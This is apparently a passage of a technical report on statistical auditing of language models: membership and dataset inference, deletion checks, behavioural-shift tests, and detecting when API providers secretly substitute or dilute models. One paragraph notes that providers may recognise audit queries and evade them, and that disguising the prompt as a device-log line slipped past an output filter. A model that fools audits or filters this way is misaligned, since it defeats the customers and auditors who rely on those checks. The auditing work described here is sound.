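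They accept three kinds of evidence: random strings planted in advance, watermarks, and long passages that the model reproduces word for word. With planted strings, the owner draws one string at random from a list of candidates and hides it in a web page. If the developer did not train on the page, the draw has no connection to how the model ranks the candidates, so the chance that the planted string lands in the top k of N candidates is at most k/N. With 100 candidates, treating a first-place rank as evidence of training has a false-alarm rate of at most 1%, so the audit needs to score only 100 strings and needs no held-out data. The owner has to plant the string before the developer collects the page, and the auditor needs the model's losses, or a substitute for them, to rank the candidates.

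For smaller models, researchers can create the missing comparison by training reference models. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes and Shumailov (2025) trained reference models with up to a billion parameters for one of the strongest known attacks. The attack succeeded against pre-trained language models, but with an AUC below 0.7 in practical settings. Even an AUC of 0.6 would reduce the requirement to about 170 records. A better comparison can therefore reduce the number of queries needed as well as prevent errors, but an outside auditor of a large commercial model can't train the reference models this one requires.

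### Correct deletions that fail the audit

If a model's owner really has removed some data, a membership test should not distinguish those data from data the model never saw. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, tested whether the usual comparison passes a deletion that is correct by construction. They fine-tuned two small language models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 1,000 texts, then repeated the fine-tuning from the same starting point without 200 of them. They divided each text's loss under the retrained model by its loss under the original base model, and compared the 200 omitted texts with 300 texts they had not used for fine-tuning. The AUC for separating the two groups should have been about 0.5.

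| Comparison texts | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| ArxivMIA (abstracts of scientific papers) | 0.474 | 0.473 |
| BookMIA, as published | 0.122 | 0.257 |
| BookMIA, unused texts from the same pool | not tested | 0.523 |

Because the score is a loss, an AUC below 0.5 means that the omitted texts looked more like training data than the comparison texts did. Sampling error cannot explain the BookMIA results. With 200 and 300 texts, the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is about 0.026, so 0.257 is about nine standard errors below 0.5. A small query set does not protect against a mismatch this large, because under the formula for pooled records, roughly 25 texts would be enough to declare the Qwen deletion a failure, and about eight would be enough for Llama.

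BookMIA labels texts by whether the *base* model probably saw them in its original training. Gulati and Wunder took all 1,000 fine-tuning texts from the "probably seen" pool and the comparison texts from the "probably not seen" pool. Fine-tuning on the remaining 800 probably made the rest of their pool look familiar too. When they replaced the comparison texts with unused ones from the same pool as the fine-tuning texts, the Qwen result moved to 0.523. They made this correction after seeing the failure, and only for one model, so it supports their explanation but doesn't settle it. Checking the base model beforehand would not have revealed the problem, because its result was 0.460, which looks harmless.

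Gulati and Wunder propose accepting a comparison only if exact retraining gives an average AUC between 0.45 and 0.55. They suggest retraining a few times to check the comparison, then using it to judge deletion methods that need less computation. An owner who could retrain exactly for every request would use the retrained model instead.

An AUC near 0.5 is still not enough to show that deletion worked. One method that takes less compute trains the model to do worse on the deleted texts and better on the rest. On ArxivMIA, four of the seven strengths tested gave an average AUC inside the band, but the attack failed at those strengths because the training had broken the model, raising its perplexity on the texts it was supposed to keep at least twelvefold.

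Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, make a more general argument that a failed attack does not show forgetting. An attack learns to separate members from items the model never saw, but deleted items belong to neither group. Many deletion methods actively push the model away from them, so they can escape detection because they look odd rather than because they look unseen. Sun and colleagues bound the attack's error rate on deleted items by the sum of three terms:

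- its error rate on its own training sample;
- a statistical term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the size of that sample;
- a mismatch term, √(D/2).

Here D is the logarithm of the largest ratio of any kind of item's share of the attack's training data to its share of the deleted items. The mismatch term does not depend on m, so collecting more reference data of the wrong kind doesn't reduce it. Even if no kind of item is over-represented by more than 2%, the term allows ten percentage points of error. This is an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that a large error occurs or establish Sun and colleagues' claim that the bias is unavoidable.

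Their alternative estimates what share ρ of the deleted items now looks like non-members, by finding the mixture of members and non-members that best matches them. But this assumes that deleted items resemble such a mixture, which is hard to reconcile with the argument that they are a different kind of thing. Suppose members score 0 on some feature, non-members score 1, and an overly aggressive deletion has pushed the deleted items to 1.3. The best-fitting mixture is then ρ = 1, or complete forgetting, although the deleted items are easy to tell from non-members. Sun and colleagues also report a range for ρ from repeated resampling, but that range reflects only sampling error, so it would not reveal this problem. The method needs the model's internal features, so a black-box auditor would have to apply it to output scores instead.

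### Making the missing comparison data

*Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* offers a way to test for training use without real held-out texts. The researchers first fine-tuned a model on some of one blogger's posts, then compared two groups of posts that the model had not seen. Although they had shuffled the posts before splitting them, ordinary dataset inference gave a false positive for training use in all five versions of the test, with p-values of 0.002 or less.

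*Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* attributes this to small differences in content between posts. It can also be described as the clustering problem, since the test treated excerpts from the same post as independent. Because the split was random, a test that shuffled whole posts between the groups should have kept false alarms at 5%. Some apparent mismatches may therefore need a better test rather than better data.

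The method itself has four steps.

1. The auditor cuts the suspect texts into short passages and fine-tunes a language model on some of them.
2. For each remaining passage, this generator reads the beginning and writes a new ending. The real endings become the suspect set and the new ones the held-out set.
3. The auditor trains one classifier to tell real endings from synthetic ones by their text alone, and another that also sees membership scores from the target model.
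4. A t-test checks whether the second classifier separates the two sets better than the first. If it does, the auditor concludes that the target trained on the suspect texts.

Step 3 is essential because synthetic text also differs from the real text it is compared with. *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations* (Naseh and Mireshghallah, 2025) replaced human-written non-members with machine-written continuations, and one attack's AUC fell from 0.66 to 0.20. The attack rated the synthetic texts as more likely to be training data than the real training data, because language models assign high probability to text written by other language models. When the method's developers left out the correction for this, the test reported that data had been used for training whether or not it had.

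With the correction, the method gave the right verdict on all 16 parts of the Pile tested, both for texts the model had trained on and for texts it had not. By the formula behind the rule of three, finding no false alarms in 16 sets the model had not trained on is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 17%. Fewer than 1,000 queries, counting real and synthetic endings together, gave p < 0.05 on most datasets. The paper reports p < 0.01 on all of them with 2,000 queries, although its main results, apparently from tests of the same size, include p-values of 0.04 for Wikipedia and 0.02 for a set of medical grant abstracts. These counts leave out the 2,000 endings used to train the second classifier, though the target model has to score those too.

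The method assumes that the text-only classifier can detect every difference in the text that the target model can. But the classifier is a tiny two-layer network, and the target model is far better at picking up such differences. If the target's output is affected by some quirk of synthetic writing that the classifier can't detect, the resulting gap looks like evidence that the text was used in training.

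*Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses a control that could catch this. It repeats the whole audit on a "blind" model trained on entirely different data, and counts only the target's excess accuracy over the blind model as evidence. The control works if the auditor can find a comparable model that certainly did not train on the suspect data.

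*Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* describes a method that requires no held-out texts and no access to the target model beyond its written answers. The auditor takes five open models that never trained on the disputed dataset, fine-tunes a copy of each on it, and checks whether the target's answers are more like those of the originals or the copies. When the targets had trained on unrelated data instead, the method raised no false alarms in 20 models for any of four datasets. When they had trained on the other half of the same dataset, it wrongly flagged two of 20 for one dataset and three of 20 for another. The false-alarm rate thus depended on the targets' training data, which an outside auditor usually doesn't know.

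### Estimating how much of a dataset a developer used

Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*, ask what share of a set of images a developer used. They make a synthetic variant of each suspect image to serve as a non-member, and pass the suspect images through the generator's encoder and decoder so that both sets carry the same digital artefacts. They then use a statistical method to estimate what share of the suspect set has membership scores that differ from those of the non-members.

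The generator has to be a different type of model from the target. A diffusion model, which produces images by removing noise step by step, processes other diffusion models' images unusually easily, so those images would look like its training data.

The table gives the average error in the estimated share for one of the four estimation methods tested. RAR-XXL and VAR-30 build images piece by piece, and DiT-RF-XL is a diffusion model.

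| Suspect images | RAR-XXL | VAR-30 | DiT-RF-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.203 | 0.214 | 0.265 |
| 500 | 0.101 | 0.111 | 0.268 |
| 1,000 | 0.081 | 0.099 | 0.279 |
| 2,000 | 0.072 | 0.089 | 0.303 |

More images reduce the error on the first two models, although by less and less, but they don't help on the diffusion model. If the true shares were spread evenly between 0 and 1, an auditor who always answered "half" would have an average error of 0.25, so the diffusion model estimates are no better than a fixed guess. With 1,000 images and *real* non-members, the error on the same model was 0.065. The synthetic comparison caused most of the error, and a query set 20 times as large did not remove it. For one of the other estimators, the error on this model fell from 0.356 to 0.203 with more images, but that was still about twice its error with real non-members.

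Łapacz and colleagues did not test suspect sets that the developer had never used, because other methods already cover that case, but it matters most to an innocent developer in a dispute. Their synthetic comparison tended to overestimate small shares before they added the encoding step, so an estimate of a few per cent is weak evidence of any use.

### Testing for more than a stated margin

An auditor who can't remove a mismatch can allow for it. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) uses the null hypothesis that two models' behaviour differs by no more than a tolerance ε, instead of the null that it is identical. Behaviour here means the distribution of a score, such as the toxicity of each response.

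In a simple test of a rate, adding a margin raises the threshold by ε. If ε is at least as large as the bias b, the false alarm rate stays at or below 5% for every n, instead of climbing towards 99% as n grows. Like a tolerated gap in a fairness audit, the margin increases the number of queries needed. With a margin of 0.02 and no actual bias, detecting a difference of 0.05 takes about 2,380 queries instead of 857.

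Richter and colleagues' own test works like a series of bets. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and sends each prompt to both models. The auditor bets on how the two scores will differ, using a small neural network trained on the earlier responses. A good bet multiplies the stake by more than 1, and the auditor then divides the result by exp(ε). If the difference is within the tolerance, the stake does not grow on average. The auditor reports a change once the stake reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05.

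With ε = 0 and up to 2,000 responses, the test detected almost 80% of even the least altered versions of a Llama model whose safety training had been removed. False alarms stayed below 5%, but both sets of responses in that check came from the same model under the same conditions, so the comparison was as good as it could be.

Dividing by exp(ε) can greatly reduce the test's power. Suppose one model gives a bad response 50% of the time and the other 40%, independently. The best possible bets raise the logarithm of the stake by only about 0.010 per prompt on average. With ε = 0.02, the division lowers it by 0.02 per prompt, so the stake tends to shrink and the test will probably never detect the gap, even though it is five times the tolerance. For yes/no scores near 50%, the gap has to exceed roughly √ε, or 14 percentage points here, for the stake to grow. Richter and colleagues' guarantee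 of eventual detection requires the stake to keep growing, so it does not apply in this example.

To set a margin, the auditor also has to put an upper limit on the bias, for example by measuring how much harmless variants differ, such as the same model with different sampling settings. If the bias could be as large as b in either direction, the margin has to be b to prevent false alarms, but a true difference of Δ might show up as only Δ − b. The audit is therefore guaranteed to detect only violations larger than 2b. With b = 0.02, detecting a violation of 0.05 could take about 21,400 queries, and no number of queries can guarantee detecting one below 0.04.

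## Whether the fault shows in every response or only in some

If a fault affects every response, each query gives some evidence of it, and a few queries may be enough. If it affects 5% of responses, five queries will produce no affected response 77% of the time, and no scoring method can then detect the fault from those responses. How widely the fault shows explains much of the disagreement over whether an audit needs a few queries or thousands.

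Model swaps are a good test of whether it matters that a fault shows in every response, because they range from full substitution to slight dilution. Zhang, Zhang and Qin studied both with a single method, IRIS. The earlier 20-query example followed their calibration procedure.

### Prompts that ask for random output

IRIS has six main prompts, which ask for a coin flip, a digit, a whole number from 1 to 100, 8 random bits, 16 random bits or 8 random digits. The replies are far from random, and their patterns differ between models. For example, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b started 41% of its digit strings with 274 when its reasoning effort was set low.

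Before the audit, the auditor collects replies from the genuine model and from a library of other models. Software turns each reply into a list of up to 179 features, such as how often each symbol appears and which symbol tends to follow which. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, then learns to name the model behind a reply. The score of a new reply y is

s(y) = −log P̂(genuine | y),

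where P̂ is the probability that the classifier gives to the genuine model. A reply with a probability of 90% scores about 0.1, and one with a probability of 1% scores about 4.6, so a high score means that the reply is atypical of the genuine model.

IRIS uses a temperature of 1 because at zero a model usually repeats one string, so a second call adds no information. The number of calls needed also depends on the prompt. On a set of closely related models, the best prompts for strings reached an AUC of at least 0.95 with a single call, but the coin-flip prompt did not reach that in 48 calls.

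### When every response comes from the substitute

To test for substitution, the auditor averages the scores of n replies and compares the average with a threshold. Here, the AUC is the probability that n replies from a substitute have a higher average score than n replies from the genuine model. The ranking error is one minus the AUC.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin show that the error of such a test falls exponentially with n. Suppose the threshold τ lies above the genuine model's mean score and below the substitute's. For any t > 0, the chance that a genuine endpoint's average reaches the threshold is at most

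(E[exp(t(s − τ))])ⁿ.

Because the calls are independent, the expected value of a product over n calls is the product of n equal expected values, which gives the power n. Since τ is above the genuine mean, a small enough t makes the quantity in brackets less than 1, and each extra call multiplies the bound by that quantity. The same argument with the signs reversed bounds the chance that a substitute's average stays below τ. Two batches can be ranked in the wrong order only if at least one is on the wrong side of τ, so the ranking error also falls exponentially.

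Zhang, Zhang and Qin tested this on 17 models through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many providers. With the eight-digit prompt, the AUC reached 0.99 by eight calls. If each call cut the ranking error by the same proportion, taking it from 50% with no calls to 1% with eight, the cut was about 39% per call, and five more calls would bring the error below 0.1%. With a library of 45 models, the AUC at eight calls was 0.98, and the classifier picked the right model in 85% of cases.

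This is consistent with the planning rule that halving a difference quadruples the number of queries needed. The exponential law describes how the error for one pair of models falls with more queries, at a rate that depends on the pair. For small differences, that rate is proportional to the square of the gap between the two models' mean scores.

The law also requires that the two mean scores differ. Zhang, Zhang and Qin give an example in which scores can be −1, 0 or 1. The genuine model gives these scores with probabilities of 45%, 10% and 45%, and the substitute with 5%, 90% and 5%. Both models' scores average zero, so a test of the average cannot tell the models apart, however many calls it uses. A test that used the whole distribution would cut its error by about 40% with each call.

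Longer replies do not reliably replace more calls. Each symbol in a reply depends on those before it, so 16 symbols are not 16 independent pieces of evidence. When Zhang, Zhang and Qin asked three sizes of one model for strings of symbols, a single reply identified the size 94% of the time with 16 symbols, 100% with 32, 97% with 64, 83% with 128 and 89% with 256.

IRIS was also compared with earlier tests on six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, using the 16-bit prompt. FLIPS, an earlier fingerprinting method, also asks for random strings. The MMD test is by Gao and colleagues, and the rank test is adapted from one by Zhu and colleagues.

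| Test | AUC with 1 call | AUC with 8 calls |
|---|---|---|
| IRIS | about 0.99 | about 1.00 |
| FLIPS | 0.990 | 0.9999 |
| MMD test | 0.111 | 0.993 |
| Rank test, adapted | 0.634 | 0.726 |

The MMD test needs pairs of responses within each sample, so it fails with one call. With eight calls it does nearly as well as IRIS and FLIPS. The comparison also favours IRIS and FLIPS because Gao et al. and Zhu et al. designed their tests for ordinary prompts.

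The prompt seems to matter more than the classifier. A generic text classifier, given the same random strings, identified the right Qwen3 model 86% of the time after one reply and 99.7% after eight. IRIS did so 93% and 99.9% of the time. This supports the argument that well-chosen queries can replace a larger query set, at least when the provider substitutes the model on every request.

Such a sensitive test also detects differences that a customer might not call substitution. Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared pairs of companies that serve the same open-weight model, using 80 replies from each company to each of two prompts. They could tell the companies apart in 14 of 15 pairs. A single reply was enough to distinguish two companies that both advertised an 8-bit version of Mistral Nemo, with an AUC of 1.00. The only pair they could not distinguish served Llama 3.3 70B in two different 16-bit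 formats.

### When only some responses do

Let P be the distribution of the genuine model's replies and R that of the substitute's. If the provider sends each request to the substitute with probability ε, independently of the others, the endpoint's replies follow the mixture

Q = (1 − ε)P + εR.

If a substitute model writes only a fraction ε of the responses, the number of queries needed for a test of the mean score, as for the rank test, grows roughly as 1/ε². Detecting a substitute that writes 10% of the responses therefore takes about 100 times as many queries as detecting the same model when it writes all of them. Averaging is a poor way to find a few odd responses because the many ordinary ones dilute their effect on the mean.

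The auditor can instead count tells, which are replies that score above a threshold the auditor set in advance. Let q now be the chance that a substitute's reply is a tell, and a the chance that a genuine reply is one.

The simplest rule reports dilution as soon as one tell appears. Each query produces a tell with probability at least εq, so the chance of seeing none in n queries is at most

(1 − εq)ⁿ ≤ exp(−εqn).

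Setting the right-hand side equal to δ, the allowed probability of a miss, gives

n = ln(1/δ)/(εq).

For a 5% miss rate, this is about 3/(εq) queries, a form of the rule of three. The deletion audit needed 6.3/q queries because it had to collect three telling responses rather than one. Under the any-tell rule, halving ε only doubles the number of queries.

The quantity q is the share of a substitute's replies that are tells, meaning they carry evidence of the substitution. Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared 4-bit versions of small Qwen3 models with the 16-bit originals and found that 35% of the 4-bit replies were tells for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, 74% for the 1.7-billion model and 100% for the 4-billion model. At 10% dilution, the formula therefore gives a requirement of about 86 queries for the smallest model and 30 for the largest.

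However, the genuine model can also produce tells. If each of its replies is a tell with probability a, an honest endpoint fails the any-tell rule with probability 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ, which is at most na. Keeping the false alarm rate to 5% with 60 queries requires a to be below about 1 in 1,200. The low 1/ε query count therefore applies only if some replies are common from the substitute and almost never come from the genuine model.

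If the auditor can't push a that low without losing q as well, a few tells are normal, and the auditor has to show that there are too many. The tell rate rises from a to a + ε(q − a), and for small ε the planning rule gives

n ≈ (z₁₋α + z₁₋δ)² a(1 − a)/(ε²(q − a)²).

This grows as 1/ε². The random variation in the number of genuine tells stays almost the same while the signal shrinks with ε.

Suppose q is 0.8, and the auditor wants 5% false alarms and 90% power. If genuine replies never contain tells, the any-tell rule needs 29 queries at 10% dilution and 58 at 5%. If 5% of genuine replies contain tells, the auditor needs about 109 queries at 10% dilution and about 369 at 5%, allowing for the different variances. At lower dilutions, halving the dilution comes closer to quadrupling the number of queries needed.

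A better test could not always avoid this. Zhang, Zhang and Qin prove that any test with false-alarm rate α and miss probability δ needs at least

(1 − α − δ)²/(ε²χ²)

queries, where χ² is the sum of (R(y) − P(y))²/P(y) over all possible replies y. It is large when the substitute often gives replies that the genuine model almost never gives. If χ² is 100, this floor is below one query at 10% dilution, so it rules nothing out. At 0.1% dilution it is about 7,200 queries, three times what the any-tell formula would suggest even if every substitute reply were a tell. A model that samples at a temperature of 1 gives almost any string some small probability, so the 1/ε law can hold only down to some value of ε.

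### From ranking errors to verdicts

Zhang, Zhang and Qin mixed real replies from the 17 models to imitate diluted endpoints. For each pair of models that differed enough, they looked for the smallest n at which diluted batches outranked honest ones with an AUC of 0.95. The median over pairs was about 64 queries at 5% dilution, 32 at 10%, 16 at 20% and 8 at 40%. These medians fit the 1/ε law almost exactly, but all four are powers of two, probably because the researchers tried only those sizes.

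The test that they propose for actual use was much weaker. It sends 80 queries and reports dilution if the share of tells is above the genuine rate at p < 0.01. These are its average detection rates over the same kind of pairs:

| Share of requests sent to the substitute | Power with 80 queries |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.11 |
| 10% | 0.30 |
| 20% | 0.67 |
| 30% | 0.85 |
| 50% | 0.96 |

By one measure, 64 queries appear to be enough to detect 5% dilution, but by the other, 80 queries miss it 89% of the time. One reason is that a test with a high AUC can have much lower power at a low false-alarm rate. If the batch scores of honest and diluted endpoints are normally distributed with equal variance, a test with an AUC of 0.95 has 75% power at a 5% false-alarm rate and only 50% at 1%.

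The larger reason is probably that the 80-query test allows for tells in genuine replies. Its threshold counts about 5% of genuine replies as tells, so 80 of them contain four on average, and an auditor who knows that rate must see at least ten to reach p < 0.01. Even if every reply from the substitute is a tell, the expected total is only about eight at 5% dilution, compared with about 27 at 30%. The number of queries the test needs therefore follows the 1/ε² law at small fractions.

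The two sets of figures also differ because one uses a median, which ignores how badly the hardest pairs do, and the other uses an average, which includes them. The ranking experiment used all 179 features, while the 80-query test leaves out those that measure the length and format of a reply, because they can change for harmless reasons. In a separate test of six leading models, leaving those features out raised the median number of queries needed from about 32 to 64 at 10% dilution. Some pairs were still undetectable with 256 queries at 5% or 10% dilution.

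When Zhang, Zhang and Qin applied a stricter test, fixing the false-alarm rate in advance and requiring 95% power, the number of queries still grew almost in proportion to 1/ε for two clearly different substitutes. Setting a threshold that strict took thousands of genuine replies. An auditor can therefore choose between a small query set with a strict threshold and a larger one with a threshold that is easier to set.

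The auditor doesn't have to know the substitute in advance. Removing the substitute's replies from the library lowered power at 30% dilution only from 0.85 to 0.78. Removing every model except the genuine one had a larger effect. A detector trained only on the genuine model's replies recognised about 13% of substitute replies as tells, compared with 98% for the full classifier, so by the any-tell formula it needs about seven times as many queries.

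If the substitute is known, auditors can also use the share of replies that are tells, f, to estimate how often the provider uses it. The estimate is (f − a)/(q − a), where a is the share of tells in the original model's replies and q is the share in the substitute's. With 80 queries, the estimate was off by about 0.04 for a typical pair.

### Models that are too similar

The detection rates exclude 54 of the 272 ordered pairs of models because, in those pairs, the substitute's tell rate was less than 15 percentage points above the genuine model's. With them included, the share of pairs that the test detects with at least 95% power at 30% dilution falls from 64% to about 51%.

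Some of the 54 are closely related, such as Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, or GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini. Missing these pairs matters because a smaller model from the same family is an obvious substitute for a provider who wants to save money without customers noticing.

In other cases, the genuine model's replies are too ordinary, so the classifier rarely rules that model out. Detection therefore depends on which model replaces which, and a model that is easy to spot as a replacement may be hard to protect from being replaced.

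IRIS could distinguish all 17 models when the substitute answered every request, reaching an AUC of 0.99 by eight calls. When two models are similar, the evidence is spread thinly over many replies instead of concentrated in a few odd ones. Averaging can pick up this evidence if every reply contributes some, but not if most replies are genuine, because too few are then informative.

Changing a model's settings produces even weaker evidence. For a small change in temperature, the separation between the two sets of replies grows only with the square of the change. At every level of dilution, 256 queries were too few to reliably distinguish the same Qwen3 model at temperatures of 1.0 and 0.9. Zhang, Zhang and Qin regard this as an advantage, because a provider that adjusts the temperature has not swapped the model.

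All of these figures also assume that the provider treats audit queries like any other query. Zhu and colleagues warn that the provider may recognise them, in which case ε can be zero for the auditor whatever it is for customers. In one test, a simple text classifier recognised all 13 obvious prompts and three of four reworded ones. Asking the model to put the random bits inside a made-up device-log line got past a filter that looked for bare bit strings in the output, and the replies still identified the model. Zhang, Zhang and Qin accept that a provider that recognises the purpose of the request could still evade the audit.

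### A fault in 16% of requests

Partial faults also arise by accident. In August 2025, Anthropic's systems began sending some requests for its model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). According to Anthropic's incident report *Model output quality* (2025), a bug degraded responses to "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August to 4 September, and its impact grew from 29 August. InfoQ (2025), reporting on the company's later technical account, says Anthropic's systems misrouted 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. Chauvin and colleagues point out that the problems still went undetected for weeks.

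If every affected response had visibly shown the fault, an auditor would have needed 3.0/0.16, or about 19, queries in that hour for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If only one in ten had shown it, the auditor would have needed about 190. The second assumption may be closer to the truth, because a misrouted request did not necessarily get a visibly bad answer. Nobody has published how often affected responses visibly showed this fault.

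The bug was also easiest to detect at its peak. An unofficial summary, *a postmortem of three recent issues*, puts the affected share at about 0.8% when the bug began, and at no more than 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that also offers Claude.

| Affected share of requests | Queries if every affected response is a tell | Queries if one in ten is |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | about 19 | about 190 |
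| 0.8% | about 375 | about 3,700 |
| 0.18% | about 1,700 | about 16,600 |

These are minimum figures for an audit that treats a single tell as proof. An audit with 375 queries keeps its false-alarm rate to 5% only if no more than about one normal response in 7,500 looks like a tell. Ordinary bad answers are far more common than that, so an auditor who judged responses by their quality would have had to compare rates of bad answers, which takes many more queries.

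The formula also assumes that each request has an independent chance of being affected, but Anthropic's routing was "sticky". Once the wrong server had handled a request, it was likely to handle the follow-ups too. If the routing had been perfectly sticky, an auditor who sent all 19 queries in one session would have had an 84% chance of seeing no affected responses, even at the peak.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin simulated a milder version of this with 80 queries and 30% of requests going to the substitute. The test detected nearly every case when the provider routed each request separately. It detected 97% of cases when requests were routed in blocks averaging four, and 77% with blocks of 16. Eighty queries fill only about five blocks of 16, so there is a 17% chance that none of them reaches the substitute. An auditor can reduce this problem by spreading the queries over separate sessions, accounts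 and times of day.

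## How much reference data a small query budget requires

The any-tell rule needs only about 3/(εq) queries, but it is safe only if genuine replies are almost never tells, and the auditor needs reference data to show this. An audit that makes fewer calls to the endpoint may therefore need more reference data for calibration. The calculations below assume that the reference data come from the same distribution as an honest endpoint's replies, so that only their quantity matters.

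### Sixty reference responses for every query

As before, a is the chance that a genuine reply is a tell. To keep false alarms to α over n queries, the any-tell rule needs

a ≤ α/n.

The auditor can only estimate a. Suppose N fresh responses from the genuine model include no tells. By the rule of three, a could still be as high as about 3/N at 95% confidence, so the audit is safe only if 3/N is no more than α/n. This limits the number of queries:

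n ≤ αN/3.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin calculated the limit for IRIS with the exact formula instead of the rule of three. At α = 0.05 the two agree:

| Clean reference responses N | αN/3 | Published limit on n |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16.7 | 16 |
| 3,000 | 50 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 166.7 | 166 |

Each query to the target thus requires 60 reference responses at α = 0.05 and 300 at α = 0.01. An honest endpoint is more likely to produce a tell by chance in a longer audit, so the auditor needs a stricter threshold and more reference data to verify it.

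Detecting rarer dilution takes more queries and more reference responses. Putting n = 3/(εq) into the limit gives N ≈ 9/(αεq). If every reply from the substitute is a tell, detecting 10% dilution takes 30 queries and 1,800 reference responses, and detecting 1% takes 300 queries and 18,000 reference responses. For the 4-bit version of the smallest Qwen3 model, detecting 10% dilution takes 86 queries and about 5,100 reference responses. Zhang, Zhang and Qin conclude that a few thousand reference responses can support the any-tell rule down to about 10% dilution, and that rarer dilution takes tens of thousands.

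These figures are the best case, with no tells among the N responses. A single tell raises the upper bound on a from 3/N to about 4.7/N, which cuts the limit at N = 3,000 from 50 queries to 31. The auditor also can't count the responses used to choose the threshold toward N, because a threshold just above the highest score in a sample always gives zero tells in that sample. Zhang, Zhang and Qin use one set of responses to choose the threshold and a separate set to bound a.

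The auditor can reuse reference data across audits. Zhang, Zhang and Qin suggest preparing the audit plan in the background and refreshing it periodically, so that each new audit needs only its own queries. If calibration uses 3,000 reference responses and each audit uses 50 queries, it takes 60 audits to make as many calls as the calibration did.

### How far a threshold can be off

Conformal prediction methods set thresholds by ranking calibration scores. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends about 1,000 calibration points for most purposes. If the auditor wants a threshold that passes 90% of normal cases, 1,000 points typically give one that passes between 88% and 92%.

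The any-tell rule needs a much more extreme threshold, which is harder to estimate from the same amount of reference data. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) shows that if the intended false-alarm rate per response is r, the actual rate varies between calibration sets of N points with a relative spread of roughly 1/√(Nr). With 1,000 points, the spread is 10% of the intended rate when r is 10%, and 32% when r is 1%. A 50-query any-tell audit needs r = 0.1%, and at that level the spread is as large as the intended rate.

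Standard conformal guarantees hold only on average over calibration sets. Suppose the auditor sets the threshold at the highest of N reference scores. An honest endpoint's n scores come from the same distribution, so if there are no ties, each of the N + n scores is equally likely to be the highest. The endpoint fails if one of its scores is the highest, which has probability n/(N + n). Keeping this to 5% takes 19 reference responses per query, about a third of the 60 above. But each auditor has only one calibration set, and with 19 responses per query, 38% of sets would give a false-alarm rate above 5%, compared with about 5% of sets with 60 per query.

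The same constraint arises in gene editing. *What Conformal Selection Can Certify in CRISPR Off-Target Design* (Malekpouri and Lotfi, 2026) examines how to pick safe guides, the RNA sequences that steer a gene-editing tool to its target. With N laboratory-tested guides, the smallest p-value a candidate can get is 1/(N + 1), so approving one guide from a pool of n at error rate α requires N ≥ n/α − 1. For a pool of 2,000 and an error rate of 10%, that is 19,999 tested guides. The public dataset used in the paper contains ten, and the procedure approved nothing in at least 96.7% of trials.

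### What happened when calibration was thin

IRIS went wrong in several ways with too little reference data. With 1,000 calibration responses, the any-tell rule had a false-alarm rate of 9% to 14% on the 16-bit prompt, but at most 4% on the eight-digit prompt. Replies to the 16-bit prompt often repeat the same strings, so many share a score and the auditor can't set the threshold as precisely.

The 80-query test compares the target's share of tells with the genuine model's. Its false-alarm rate averaged 1.7% across pairs of models, with a median of zero, but reached 55.7% for one pair. The worst cases came from 22 pairs for which the fresh sample of genuine replies happened to contain no tells. The test then treated the genuine rate as zero, much as the Wald interval does after a perfect record, so a few ordinary tells were enough to fail an endpoint that was serving the genuine model.

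Zhang, Zhang and Qin fixed this by replacing the normal approximation with an exact binomial test and comparing the target with a Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the genuine rate instead of with the observed rate. After a sample with no tells, the test now allows for a genuine rate of up to 2.3%. The average false-alarm rate fell to 0.65%, and the share of pairs with a rate above 5% fell from 7.8% to 2.8%, but power at 30% dilution dropped from 0.85 to 0.78.

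One pair still had a false-alarm rate of 39%. Its calibration sample contained no tells, but 6.2% of the genuine replies set aside for the audit were tells. The bound allows for ordinary sampling error in the calibration sample, but not for a difference this large between two samples from the same model.

In another experiment, IRIS set its own number of queries, with targets of a 5% false-alarm rate and 90% power at 30% dilution. Each pair had only about 33 responses for calibration. IRIS used 112 queries on average, but average power was 73%, and only 17.8% of the 258 feasible pairs reached 90% power. The false-alarm rate averaged 1.3% but was 47.5% for the worst pair.

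With N = 33 reference responses, the limit derived above, αN/3, is about 0.55, so the auditor could not certify an any-tell audit of even one query. A test that counts tells can still work, but it has to allow for a genuine tell rate of up to 6.7%, the 90% upper bound when none of the 33 responses is a tell.

IRIS also tried four thresholds for each pair and kept the one that seemed to need the fewest queries. This favours thresholds that look good by luck, because any of the four upper bounds could be too low by chance. Correcting for this means giving each bound a quarter of the total error probability, which raises the bound for 33 clean responses from 6.7% to 10.6%. At 20% dilution, this correction lowered the worst pair's false-alarm rate to 3.2% but raised the average number of queries from 151 to 223. At 30% dilution, the worst pair's rate was still 16.8%. Fixing one threshold in advance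 instead left worst-case rates of 76% to 93%.

### Pooling evidence takes less reference data

An auditor can rely on less extreme thresholds by combining evidence from many responses. Bates and colleagues analyze a common way of doing so. Each target response gets a p-value based on how many reference responses look at least as suspicious, and Fisher's method combines the n p-values into one test. The p-values are not independent, because an unusual calibration set shifts all of them in the same direction. In large samples, a test meant to have 5% false alarms actually has a rate of

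1 − Φ(1.645/√(1 + n/N)).

The second column below comes from this formula. The third applies their corresponding result for an auditor with an unlucky calibration set.

| Reference responses per query | Average false-alarm rate | Rate that one calibration set in ten exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 20.5% | 71.7% |
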